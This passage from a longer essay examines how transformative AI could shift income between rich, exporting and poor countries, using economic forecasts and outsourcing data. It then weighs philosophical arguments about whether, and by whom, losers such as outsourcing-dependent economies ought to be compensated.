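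If transformative AI made country A $45 billion richer and country B $15 billion poorer, A could pay B the whole $15 billion and still be $30 billion better off. If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could arrange this through taxes. Between countries, such transfers are voluntary and limited, as Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) note in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*.

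B would break even if output rose to $200 billion, because labour's 30% share would again be worth $60 billion. For a small rise in α, labour loses in the model if K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 7.4 when α is 0.5. The example assumes a ratio of about 3, so there is too little equipment for the productivity effect to outweigh the fall in labour's share. But the owners' profits have risen by 75%, and they will probably buy more equipment. Once they have about 50% more, B is back where it started, and after that it gains. In the simplest version of the model, workers always end up better off in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this can fail if land or minerals are scarce, because the owners of those resources may take the gains instead. Even if workers do gain in the long run, a clerk who loses her job at fifty may not live long enough to benefit.

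The same reasoning applies to raw materials. If AI plans delivery routes better and reduces energy waste, the world will need less oil. That is good for the climate, but a country that relies on oil exports to pay for food could be in serious trouble. Korinek and Stiglitz add that exporters of different materials would fare very differently, since AI may increase demand for some minerals.

AI may also let a few companies take the whole market. Training an advanced model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and companies with many customers collect data that helps them stay ahead. The few that survive can charge far more than their costs, and their profits go mainly to the countries where they are based. A country like B would then pay more for imports while earning less from exports.

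Korinek and Stiglitz, writing in February 2021, before ChatGPT, did not claim to know that any of this would happen. They thought labour-saving progress was possible, perhaps likely, but they also expected some AI to make workers more useful, as microscopes and thermometers did. They argued that even a 10% chance of something so disruptive would be worth preparing for.

### Whether production returns to rich countries

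If machines replace cheap labour, factories may also move. A company makes shirts abroad when the saving in wages is greater than the cost of shipping and delay. Once a robot does most of the sewing, wages matter much less, and the company may prefer to produce near its customers, a shift called reshoring. *Onshoring Through Automation; Perpetuating Inequality?* gives the example of an Adidas plant in Germany that needed only 160 workers to replace 1,000 in a comparable plant in East Asia. But Adidas closed the German plant within a few years and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia.

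In *Automation-induced reshoring and potential implications for developing economies*, a study from the research institute UNU-MERIT, Nii-Aponsah, Verspagen and Mohnen (2023) modelled scenarios in which automation lowered production costs across the rich countries and some production moved. The countries most likely to suffer were in lower-income Asia. They used a model of world trade in which each country specialises in what it is relatively good at producing (its comparative advantage), and added industries whose output is not traded across borders. Most of their data came from tables of what each country's industries buy from one another and from an international survey of adults' skills.

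The study identifies who would be vulnerable if production moved, but it does not measure whether factories moved. The evidence on what companies did is mixed. According to Brookings' *Have robots grounded the flying geese?*, robot use in rich countries has mostly coincided with more investment in low- and middle-income countries. Companies that automate can sell more, so they need more from their foreign plants, which is the productivity effect again. The relationship reverses beyond a certain number of robots per worker, but only 3% of the sample had reached that point. In Europe, however, greater use of advanced industrial robots between 2009 and 2018 was associated with more reshoring, including from Asia.

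All this evidence concerns factories. Office work might return faster, since a company that replaces a foreign call centre with software doesn't have to build anything.

### Forecasts of growth

In most forecasts, poor countries gain from AI, but less than rich ones do. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's model of the world economy to estimate effects over ten years. It assumes that AI raises a country's productivity according to how much of the country's work AI can affect, how well prepared its workers and institutions are, and whether it can get the necessary technology and data. World output rises by 1.3% in the cautious scenario and by nearly 4% in the optimistic one, while United States output rises by 1.9% and 5.6%. Advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries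 have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation closes only part of the gap.

Percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. If A's income rose by 4% and C's by 2%, each person in A would gain $4,000 and each person in C $16.

The model leaves out unemployment and divides each economy into just three sectors, so it cannot show what happens to a country that, like B, depends on call centres. Cerutti and colleagues also mention an earlier model in which robots that replace unskilled workers could reduce total income in developing countries. Whether a country like B loses seems to depend a good deal on how closely machines can substitute for the work it sells.

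The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar pattern for growth in the 2020s. Without AI, advanced economies could sustain growth of about 1.2% a year and developing economies about 4.1%. With AI, advanced economies could sustain between 1.3% and 3.6%, and developing economies at most 4.9%. These estimates assume that current patterns of AI use continue.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth range from about 0.07 to 1 percentage point a year, and most are for the United States or other rich countries. The World Bank's own scenarios include a transformative one, in which world productivity grows by about 2.7% a year, but all the scenarios assume the same boost in rich and poor countries, so they cannot show which countries would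 gain most from transformative AI.

Estimates of the jobs AI could automate also suggest that rich countries have more to lose directly. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. AI could make workers considerably more productive in 18.7% of jobs in the first group and 16.2% in the second. But these figures describe each country's jobs separately, and a Filipino call-centre worker may also lose her job because a bank in Ohio has automated its customer service. An average for all developing countries doesn't show how much that would matter in the Philippines.

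### What has happened to outsourced office work

The Philippines may stand to lose because many of its people answer calls and process paperwork for foreign companies. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people there and brought in $40 billion in 2025. The industry was still growing in November 2026, though there were concerns about entry-level jobs. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that a trade association counted 1.68 million workers in call centres and related services, up 4%.

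Growth shows signs of slowing. In July 2026, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported that revenue from exported services was still rising but job growth was slowing. The same month, the main outsourcing association lowered its 2028 forecasts for revenue and jobs, according to the headline of an article in a Chinese-language Philippine newspaper, 菲律宾商报's *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測* (2026). The association now expects 2028 revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*), which would still be growth of roughly 3% to 8% a year from 2025. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes a change of strategy from hiring more people to training workers for AI and better-paid work.

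These figures come largely from trade associations, which have an interest in sounding confident. Still, they are far from showing a national disaster. The industry's $40 billion in revenue is about $350 per person in the Philippines, so a loss as large as B's would wipe out most of that revenue. The closest the revenue figures come to a loss is the lower forecast, which is a loss only compared with what the industry had hoped to earn.

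Researchers have measured some losses in South Asia, where India has by far the largest outsourcing industry. A study described in the World Development Report compared job advertisements from about 196,000 firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI reduced advertisements by an estimated 1.6%, and by more among subsidiaries of foreign companies and firms with foreign customers. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace.

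A fall of that size matters to people looking for their first job. But the fall is in job advertisements rather than jobs, and a company can cut hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. Some of the work may also have gone to more experienced staff.

A World Bank (2026) presentation on South Asia reports that outsourcing companies adopted AI rapidly while their exports surged, and that fairly skilled younger workers lost jobs. In B, by contrast, the whole economy earns less. If the South Asian pattern lasts, India's government could in principle use the extra income to help the workers who lose their jobs, and there would be no national loss for a frontier state to compensate.

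The World Development Report also cites a study of job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. Generative AI had a strong effect on hiring in high-income countries, but in poorer ones the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Research on whether AI reduces the outsourcing of services is mixed. Some studies find that it increases outsourcing to developing countries, some find no measurable effect, and some find losses on online freelance platforms.

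The results are mixed partly because AI can make foreign workers better at their jobs. In an experiment the World Bank cites, customer-support agents in the Philippines handled 15% more work with an AI assistant. If customers want no more support than before, a company that employed 115 agents now needs only 100. But support has become cheaper, so companies may buy more of it or move more to the Philippines.

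### How far the benefits have spread

Free AI services have reached poor countries faster than earlier technologies did, but use is still very uneven. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, though the share of jobs that AI could help with was only about three times as high.

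Businesses in middle-income countries are closer behind. In 2026, the World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, about 20% had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For more advanced uses, such as software agents that carry out tasks on their own, the figures were 10% and 24%. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% used some form of AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

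Using a chatbot doesn't always help. In Kenya, an AI adviser helped small businesses that were already doing well, but weaker ones did worse with it. Owners of the weaker businesses tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the more successful owners asked for more specific advice.

Downloadable models make it harder for a few companies to take the whole market. The best of them now trail the best closed models by months, and many are cheap to run. A firm in B can adapt one to its own language without asking A's permission, and competition from such models limits what A's companies can charge. These models are probably the best evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz's third worry. That competition may not last, since the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open access has fallen steadily since 2020. Firms also need computers to run the models,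 and by mid-2025 developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, with less than 0.1% in low-income countries.

The largest gains for C might come from health and schooling. The World Development Report finds that AI tutoring has produced meaningful improvements in learning in several countries. But nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack a dependable internet connection. In health, low- and lower-middle-income countries have the worst shortages of radiologists, and software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis could do some of their work. However, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care, so there is far more evidence that the software can read an X-ray than that it helps people live longer.

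Some developing countries already earn a lot from AI by making equipment for it. The share of world trade made up of goods used to build or run AI, such as chips and servers, rose from about 13% in 2023 to nearly 17% at the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for about a third of these exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short of them by 0.3 points.

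Blaming AI for that shortfall would be a mistake. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) says that war was holding back energy importers and vulnerable economies while demand for AI lifted countries in the technology supply chain. If a poor country's fuel bill rises in the same year that Malaysia sells more chips, Malaysia has not gained at that country's expense.

The boom has also raised demand for energy and some raw materials. Electricity use by AI data centres grew by 17% in 2025, so at least for now, part of AI's effect is to increase resource use rather than reduce it. Oil exporters may still lose later if AI helps the world use less fuel, but no one has measured such a loss yet.

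### Which countries resemble B and C

The Philippines has exports similar to B's but has not yet suffered similar losses. The World Development Report also picks out Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have tried to become regional centres for exported services. Parts of their region have youth unemployment above 25%, mainly among educated people, so even a small fall in hiring could do a lot of damage. India's outsourcing firms are similarly exposed, but the country also has many software developers who can build and adapt AI, so it may well gain overall. Exporters of clothing and other simple manufactured goods in lower-income Asia would be at risk if robots took over more factory work.

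Most low-income countries look more like C. Few of their people use AI, only about 26% of their jobs are exposed to it, and they export little that generative AI can replace. Ethiopia is a fairly good example, since most of its people work in jobs that AI hardly affects. Vietnam also has many such jobs, but it sells electronics to the companies building AI, so it belongs with Malaysia and Thailand among the likely winners. A country's income therefore doesn't reliably predict which group it belongs in.

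Countries like C are easier to identify than countries like B, because we can already measure low use of AI, while nobody has yet shown that AI has made any country poorer as a whole. But most of the measurements are from 2025 or early 2026, when developing countries used AI mainly for simple tasks, so they can't rule out larger losses from transformative AI.

The groups could also change. The World Bank projects that AI will affect about 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if it improves at a moderate pace, and more than 50% if it can also do routine manual work. Ethiopia has clothing factories too, and their workers could be in the same position as the seamstress in B if robots can sew cheaply.

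## When a loss calls for compensation, and from whom

Suppose AI does cost B $300 per person. Whether A owes B compensation depends first on whether that loss counts as a harm, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether it does.

### Four baselines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out three baselines for judging harm: how someone fared before an act, how she would have fared without it, and a threshold below which nobody should fall. Pogge's comparison with just rules makes a fourth. (Aaron James's theory of fair trade uses yet another baseline, a world without trade.)

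The simplest baseline is the country's position before AI. B's people are worse off, because their income fell from $6,000 each to $5,700, while C's people still earn $800.

This comparison misses losses that growth conceals. Suppose B's other industries grew by $500 a head while AI was spreading. B's people would then earn $6,200, more than before, and would seem to have no complaint. But without AI they would have earned $6,500. The second baseline is the position the country would be in if nobody had built AI, and measured against it, B's people have each lost $300. This baseline is closer to what we ordinarily mean by harm, but using it requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Philippine outsourcing companies still earn more each year, so they could complain only on this baseline, and they would have to show how much more they would have earned without AI.

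It also matters whose AI we imagine removing. If A's companies had never built their models, companies in another frontier state would probably have built similar ones, and B's clerks would have lost the same contracts. Each frontier state could then argue that it made no difference. We can avoid this by imagining a world without any country's AI, but that only estimates how much B has lost, not how much of that loss A caused.

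The third baseline is the country's position under fair rules. Suppose that under fair trade rules, with no farm subsidies in A, C's people would earn $1,000 instead of $800. They are then $200 worse off than they should be, although AI has not affected them. B's position depends on whether fair rules would allow a bank in A to replace B's clerks with software. If they would, losing that work does not put B below this baseline.

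The last baseline is a minimum set by human rights. If the minimum is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, the average person in C falls $295 short of it. B's people are far above it even after their loss, so on this baseline nobody in B has been harmed except individuals such as the seamstress who has lost her only income.

| Baseline | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300 worse off, unless other growth hides it | No worse off |
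| If nobody had built AI | $300 worse off | No worse off |
| Fair rules | Depends on whether fair rules protect exporters | $200 worse off |
| Human-rights minimum | Above it, on average | $295 below it |

A threshold can't be the only test of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thief who steals a rich man's new convertible. The owner is still rich, but the thief has obviously harmed him. The entry therefore discusses a combined test, under which an act can harm someone either by leaving her worse off than she would have been or by leaving her below the threshold. B and C could both have a complaint under that test.

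One advantage of the threshold over the first two baselines is that it can cover people who would not have existed without AI. Transformative AI would change where people live and whom they marry, so a girl born in B in 2050 might never have existed without it. She can't say she was better off before AI, or that she would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But if AI has left her below the minimum, she can still say she is worse off than she ought to be.

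C's complaint must also meet another condition, because even on the threshold account, an act harms someone only if that person would be at or above the threshold had the agent left them alone entirely. A farmer in C would be just as poor if A's developers had never existed, so A did not harm him by building AI. If A has harmed him, it did so through the rules it upholds.

### Whether "fair rules" assume a theory of justice

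Nobody can say what C would earn under fair rules without first deciding which rules are fair. Pogge's argument, which was supposed to avoid disputes about distributive justice, therefore seems to need a theory of it.

Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, explains that Pogge starts with an account of justice that doesn't mention harm, and then concludes that imposing unjust rules harms people. This argument isn't circular, but Patten points out that it would be if the account of justice depended on who had caused what, as one passage in Pogge's book suggests. To find out whether A had caused C's poverty, we would have to know whether the rules were just, and to find that out we would have to know whether A had caused the poverty.

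Even-handed rules may not be enough for justice. Patten imagines two islands, one rich and one poor, that begin to trade under the same rules. Trade might make some people on the poor island poorer, and the even-handedness of the rules would not obviously make that just. Rawls thought that we should judge rules partly by the distribution they foreseeably produce. But once outcomes count, people who disagree about justice will also disagree about harm. Beitz, who wanted inequalities to benefit the world's worst-off people, might put C's shortfall at thousands of dollars per person, while a libertarian might put it at zero.

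Daskal tries to save a narrower version of Pogge's argument. He compares four duties: not to kill, to rescue, not to take part in institutions that kill, and not to take part in institutions that fail to rescue. The last looks like a duty not to harm, but it matters only because rescuing people matters, so it is open to Patten's objection that it relabels a duty to help. Similarly, people violate a true duty not to harm by taking part in institutions that generate poverty, but not by taking part in institutions that only fail to prevent it.

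This distinction applies to AI. If a patent rule stops a hospital in B from buying a cheap copy of a drug, the rule itself keeps the drug from patients. If no international fund exists for clerks who lose their jobs to software, the world's institutions have failed to rescue them. A libertarian has some reason to object to the patent rule but none to object to the missing fund. The fair-rules baseline therefore always assumes some view of justice, but it assumes much less when a rule actively blocks people.

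### Losing customers to a better competitor

On the second baseline B has clearly suffered a loss. But when a new bakery takes half of an old one's customers, the old baker suffers a loss too, and hardly anyone thinks the new baker owes him anything. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, and that the losers have no right to protection from it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

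The objection is strong because B was never entitled to keep its customers. A bank in A that buys bookkeeping from B may stop whenever its contract allows. It would owe B's clerks nothing if it needed less bookkeeping, and it is hard to see why it should owe them anything for buying software instead. B also took this work from clerks in A, who lost their jobs when B's outsourcing companies opened and did the same work for less. B did not compensate them. If A owes B $15 billion now, B presumably owed A something when those clerks lost their jobs.

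The philosopher Tom Parr makes a related point in an article for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. He compares two otherwise identical start-ups, one of which grows by hiring staff and the other by buying a machine. He rejects the argument, made by some people, that the second should be taxed more heavily because it caused the unemployment of the people it would otherwise have hired. If failing to hire people is enough to make a company liable, then failing to start a company is enough to make a person liable, and we would have to tax everyone who could have founded a profitable business but didn't.

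Parr's example is less convincing when applied to a company that already has staff or suppliers. The second start-up never employed anyone, whereas the bank may have relied on B's clerks for twenty years. They may have turned down other careers because the work seemed secure. This might entitle them to decent notice and perhaps a severance payment, but not to be as well off as if the bank had stayed for ever.

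So B needs to show that its loss differs from the old baker's.

### Insurance against a severe loss

The baker's town still has other employers, so he can probably find work. If AI replaces most of B's clerks within a few years, they will all be looking for jobs at once in a shrinking economy. They also could not have insured themselves, since no company sells a policy against a whole industry disappearing.

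*Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr 2022) applies an argument of Ronald Dworkin's to this kind of risk. Dworkin held that people should have at least the opportunities they would have had with access to a fair insurance market, where everyone has the same sum to spend and can buy the same policies on the same terms. People in this market know how likely a misfortune is on average, but not how likely they are to suffer it. Dworkin imagined a disease that strikes people at random after the age of forty, in a community where everyone is younger. Each person decides how much cover to buy, and nobody can complain afterwards about having bought too little.

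Real workers never had this choice, so the government has to estimate what they would have chosen. Parr thinks most would want more than an income, because they would also miss practising a skill, seeing their colleagues and having customers who value what they do. They would therefore choose retraining and economic policies that create new jobs. A government can act on these preferences without judging whether work is part of a good life. Parr thinks it should avoid that judgement because reasonable people disagree.

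Parr prefers the insurance argument to Rawls's difference principle, which is hard to apply when a government can afford either retraining or higher benefits but not both. Retraining improves people's chances of getting a responsible job and benefits improve their incomes, and the principle provides no way to weigh one against the other. The insurance argument does, because it depends on which policy people would have bought. That is hard to find out, so governments would probably have to provide what the average person would choose, which is too little for cautious people and too much for people who like to gamble.

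Parr writes about what a government should do for workers at home, but we can try applying the idea to countries. Suppose ten countries resemble B, and each has a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 per person every year. Full cover would cost $30 per person (0.1 × $300), which all ten could afford. But the same software could replace clerks in all ten at once. The scheme would then collect $30 per person and owe $300, so it would need backing from someone who gains when the others lose, such as A.

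The insurance argument also may not favour B in the end. If people didn't know which country they would be born in, they would worry far more about being born in C than about losing 5% of their income in B, so they would spend most of their premiums on cover against extreme poverty. To direct the money to B, we would have to limit the policy to losses from AI, and that limit is hard to justify to someone in C.

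Besides, an insurer pays for losses it did not cause. If people in B have a claim under an imaginary insurance policy, they are owed a fair share of protection against bad luck, and A could owe it without having wronged anyone. The severity of the loss is a good reason to help B, and perhaps a reason of justice, but it doesn't make competition wrong.

### The case for taxing automation

B's second reply is that the competition was unfair. A runner can't complain just because she lost a race, but she can if the winner started ten metres ahead.

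The tax system may give automation that kind of start. Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'* describes research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the United States had taxed labour at an average of 25% over several decades. They argued that the difference between this rate and the tax on capital, such as equipment, encourages companies to automate. Some of the machines are hardly better than the people they replace. With self-checkout, for example, the average shopper scans groceries more slowly than a trained cashier. The three economists would tax automation where it adds little to productivity.

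Parr accepts that this is a sensible aim but doubts that governments could achieve it. They would have to estimate how much each piece of technology adds to productivity, and often nobody knows how people will use a technology or what its long-term effects will be. He would rather raise the tax on all companies' profits and spend the money on people who lose their jobs. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (2022), he argues that we can embrace automation as long as we compensate these people by creating new job opportunities.

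Tax Research UK, a website about tax policy, summarises an economics paper that comes to the opposite conclusion. According to the paper, universal basic income, retraining and higher taxes on capital might soften the effects of automation, but companies would still have the same incentive to automate too much. Only a tax on each act of displacement, equal to its cost to society, would correct that incentive. This argument supports discouraging some automation, but not paying anyone in particular. If A introduced the tax, it could spend all the revenue at home, and it might not count B's losses as part of the cost.

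Parr thinks people would choose an automation tax only if automation became far faster than it is now, because the tax would also deprive them of cheaper goods and more pleasant jobs. Transformative AI might make automation that fast. It would also put his own proposal in doubt, because retraining is useful only if there are jobs to train for, and he assumes that technology will keep creating them.

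The argument about taxes gives B a weaker claim to compensation than A's own workers have. When a bank in A employs a clerk at home, it pays tax on her wages, which gives it a reason to replace her. But it usually pays no such tax on clerks in B, so this tax probably encouraged it to send the work there. Only tax breaks for software put B's clerks at a disadvantage. Suppose a clerk in B costs the bank $10,000 a year, and software costs $11,000, or $9,000 after a tax break. The clerk then loses her job because of the tax break, and B has a fair complaint. But if the software costs $500 even without the tax break, she would have lost her job anyway, so as AI improves, unfair taxes explain less of B's loss.

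### Using the loser's work

B's third reply is that A's companies used the loser's own work to outcompete it. An outsourcing company in B may have recorded millions of its clerks' phone calls, and a developer may have used the recordings to train a model that now answers the calls instead. This does look different from the new bakery. It is more as if the new baker had filmed the old one at work for ten years and then opened next door using the old baker's recipes.

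If the developer took the recordings without permission, it has wronged somebody and should pay. But often the contract will have given the recordings to the bank, which was free to sell them. The clerks may never have heard of that term, and could hardly have refused it if they had. So they may still have a complaint about fairness, against their employer as much as against the developer.

Compensation for the wrong would also not match the loss. If the developer could have trained an equally good model on recordings from another country, the clerks in B would still have lost their jobs. They can therefore demand only a fair price for the recordings, which may be far less than their lost wages. Clerks whose calls nobody recorded would get nothing, even if the same model replaced them.

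### Who owns the saved wages?

Davis's argument in *Automation Creates a New Kind of Collective Property* (2025) doesn't depend on anyone having cheated. When automation destroys jobs and not enough new ones appear, some people become permanently unemployed, and the money that used to pay them becomes available for something else. Davis argues that this money is collective property and doesn't belong to business owners, so a government can use it to fund basic incomes for the unemployed without taking anything that belongs to anyone else. Since the money equals the total of the lost incomes, there should be enough for everyone who needs it.

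*How to Pay for a Post-Work World* calls this money the "displacement gain" and distinguishes it from the profit that companies make when automation raises productivity. Companies make that profit even if every displaced worker finds another job, while the displacement gain exists only if some do not. The paper argues that everyone has an equal interest in the gain, not just the people lucky enough to still have jobs, but that the unemployed should get larger basic incomes because they bear more of the burden of creating it.

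Suppose 1,000 clerks in B earn a total of $5 million a year, and a bank in A replaces them with software that costs $1 million. The bank's rivals do the same, so it cuts its fees by $3 million to keep its customers. If none of the clerks finds other work, the displacement gain is the full $5 million. The developer receives $1 million of that, part of which it spends on chips and electricity, the bank's customers save $3 million, and the bank keeps $1 million. A tax on the bank would therefore miss most of the gain, even though the total equals the lost wages.

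A more basic objection is that the money may belong to whoever saved it. If you cancel your daily newspaper, the money you save is yours. It would be yours if the newsagent found another customer, and it is hard to see how his failure to find one could make it everybody's. A defender of Davis could answer that we let companies keep their savings partly because the workers they dismiss can usually find other work. If that stopped being true for millions of people, one reason for the present property rules would disappear. This is a good argument for changing the rules, but it doesn't show that the money was collective property all along.

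Nye argues that even Nozick's libertarian theory of property, like Rawls's theory of justice, commits us to political action to raise workers' living standards as technology displaces them. Nozick held that nobody may acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if the thing had remained free for all to use. But he thought this condition was easy to satisfy, because almost everyone lives better in a market economy than in a world where nobody owns anything. A clerk in B with a reduced income would probably still live better than in such a world, but a clerk with no income at all might not.

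When more than one country is involved, it is also unclear who "everyone" includes. If the saved wages belong to the people of A, B's clerks get nothing, and if the wages belong to humanity, C has a share too. The argument also covers only the unemployed, not people who keep their jobs at lower pay. B could lose $15 billion through pay cuts without anyone losing a job, and there would be no displacement gain to share.

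### Polluters, beneficiaries and the able

Suppose B can show that it should be compensated for some of its loss. The next question is who should pay. The developer wrote the software, and the bank bought it. The bank's customers now pay lower fees, A's government taxes the profits, and many governments, including B's, made the rules under which all this happened. *Compensation Duties* (Mintz-Woo 2023) surveys the principles philosophers have proposed for a similar question about who should pay for the damage from climate change.

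Under the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put forward in 1974, whoever causes the damage pays for it. The principle is hard to apply to climate change because many polluters are dead and many did not know they were doing harm. These objections largely don't apply to AI, since most of its developers are alive and economists have published warnings about job losses for years.

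The polluter-pays principle fits job losses from AI badly in other ways. A factory could in principle sell the same goods without the smoke, but the software could hardly save the bank money if the bank kept paying the clerks. It is also unclear whether the polluter is the developer, which may not know what its customers do with the model, or the bank, which had to keep up with its rivals. Whichever is charged will probably pass some of the cost on to the bank's customers. The principle works much better for catastrophic risk, because a developer can endanger people who never dealt with it, as a factory does when it poisons a river.

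Mintz-Woo prefers a principle on which polluters compensate the people they harm, and may then collect from those who gain from the pollution without doing anything. Climate change will help a few people, such as Swedish hotel owners who get more tourists as Spain becomes too hot. People who have worked for their gains, for instance by starting a new vineyard further north, keep them. Mintz-Woo adds that society might pay an inventor extra if an invention helped to train many more doctors.

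This would give developers a reason to make AI more useful as well as safer, but it could also have strange results. If a free diagnostic model saves thousands of lives in C, C might end up owing A money for a gain that the patients did nothing to bring about.

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who have gained from an injustice owe compensation even if they took no part in it. Here that could mean the developer's shareholders and the bank's customers. With climate change, it is nearly impossible to trace who has gained from two centuries of coal and oil. AI's profits are easier to trace because they are recent and go mostly to a few companies, at least until lower prices spread the benefit. After that, the beneficiaries include the shopkeeper in B who now pays almost nothing to have his accounts done.

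Mintz-Woo also worries about incentives. If everyone who profits from climate change had to hand over the profit, nobody would make money by installing green energy, and fewer people would do it. Likewise, a company would have less reason to use AI to develop a tuberculosis drug. The main difficulty for B, though, is that the principle applies only to gains from an injustice, so B must first show that there was one. If the bank was free to switch to software, its customers have not gained from an injustice and owe nothing.

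The ability-to-pay principle assigns the cost to whoever can best afford it. In the example that is A, but a rich country with no AI industry would also have to contribute. Critics reply that being able to pay for something does not show that you ought to. They add that if rich countries should pay because they can, they should start with the worst problems they can solve, which may have nothing to do with climate change. In the example, that would mean treating sick children in C before replacing lost income in B. The ability-to-pay principle is a principle of beneficence, so it cannot support a claim to compensation.

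Some philosophers combine the principles, so that an agent must pay only if it helped cause the harm and can afford the cost. A's leading developers would then have to pay, while a small company in B that uses their models would not. But each added condition leaves fewer agents to share the cost, and perhaps too few to cover it.

A's government is the most practical payer, whoever is responsible in principle. B usually can't tax a company in A, and B's clerks have little chance of suing one. A can tax all its companies' profits, as Parr recommends, without deciding which companies replaced which clerks. If a third of A's $900 billion gain is profit, an extra five percentage points of tax would raise $15 billion, equal to B's loss. But the tax would also fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI, and they may reasonably ask why they should pay.

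### Harm that no one causes alone

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit was often the wrong way to start. The Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarises a talk in which she discussed sweatshops, where girls under sixteen may sew clothes for twelve hours a day. The shopper did not hire them, and the brand may never have dealt with them directly because a chain of contractors separates it from the factory. The usual model of responsibility, which Young called the liability model, is designed for a single harmful act that departs from acceptable conditions. Under this model, finding the person to blame absolves everyone else.

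Young proposed a "social connection" model for harms that come from the normal working of an economy. Under it, everyone who takes part in the economic process shares responsibility for changing it, and can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. This responsibility differs from guilt, so it might survive an objection like Steinhoff's, that we can't infer individual citizens' responsibility from what their state has done.

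Young thought each person's share of responsibility should depend on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise. A's developers and government have the most power, and A's shoppers are privileged. B's clerks have the strongest interest in change, and they can organise if they belong to a union. Young deliberately gave victims a share because she disliked treating them only as people who need rescuing.

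This describes the loss of B's exports fairly well. Hundreds of banks replaced their clerks for sensible reasons, and no single bank ruined the industry. But a sweatshop is unjust whatever our theory of trade, since contractors there pay less than the legal minimum and may beat workers who try to organise. The competition objection gives us reason to doubt that B's clerks have suffered an injustice at all, and sharing out the responsibility doesn't remove that doubt.

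The connection is also weaker. A shopper is connected to a seamstress because she wears what the seamstress made. The bank's customers were likewise connected to the clerk in B because they used her work, but software has replaced that work, and the customers have lost much of their power to help her. A boycott can press a company to treat its workers better, but the clerk no longer works for the bank. Young could answer that customers, bank and clerk still live under the same rules of trade and finance. But so does everyone else in the world economy, including the people of C, so the shared rules make the customers hardly more responsible for the clerk than for anyone else.

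Young's model also does not support a claim for a specific sum from a particular party, such as a clerk's claim for $5,000 in lost wages. The clerk could use it to argue that A's voters should press for retraining funds or fairer tax rules, and that her own government should join them.

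## Does the comparison with trade hold?

Trade is the natural comparison for AI, because it also raises total income while making some people poorer. The economist J. C. Ingram told a story about an entrepreneur who says he has a secret process for turning wheat and timber into cheap cameras and clothes. Some workers lose their jobs, but the public admires him as an inventor. Then people learn that he has no secret process and has been trading the wheat and timber abroad for the cameras and clothes. They turn on him, though the country is still getting the same goods for the same wheat and timber.

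Someone who thinks that people who lose from trade have a claim to compensation needs a reason to deny the same claim to people who lose from a machine. Governments have made rules about losses from trade since the 1940s, and some of those rules may also apply to AI.

### Could compensate and did compensate

Christian Barry and Scott Wisor, in *The Ethics of International Trade*, explain the gains from trade with David Ricardo's example of England and Portugal. (Christian Barry is a different person from Brian Barry, who doubted that trade is the right kind of cooperation.) In Ricardo's figures, a certain amount of cloth takes 100 workers in England and 90 in Portugal, and a certain amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer workers for both. But if England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, England needs 200 workers instead of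 220 and Portugal needs 160 instead of 170. The two countries have as much cloth and wine as before, and 30 workers can make something else.

Ricardo counted only labour, so his example cannot show one group within a country gaining while another loses. In practice, when Portugal switches from cloth to wine, its weavers may not be good at making wine. Barry and Wisor point out that if a country moves from work that needs many workers to work that needs a lot of machinery, its workers may lose while the owners of the machinery gain.

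Economists often judge such a change by the Kaldor–Hicks test, which it passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. In the three-country example, AI passes easily, even if A pays nothing, because A gains far more than B loses. The stricter Pareto test requires that nobody end up worse off, so A would actually have to pay.

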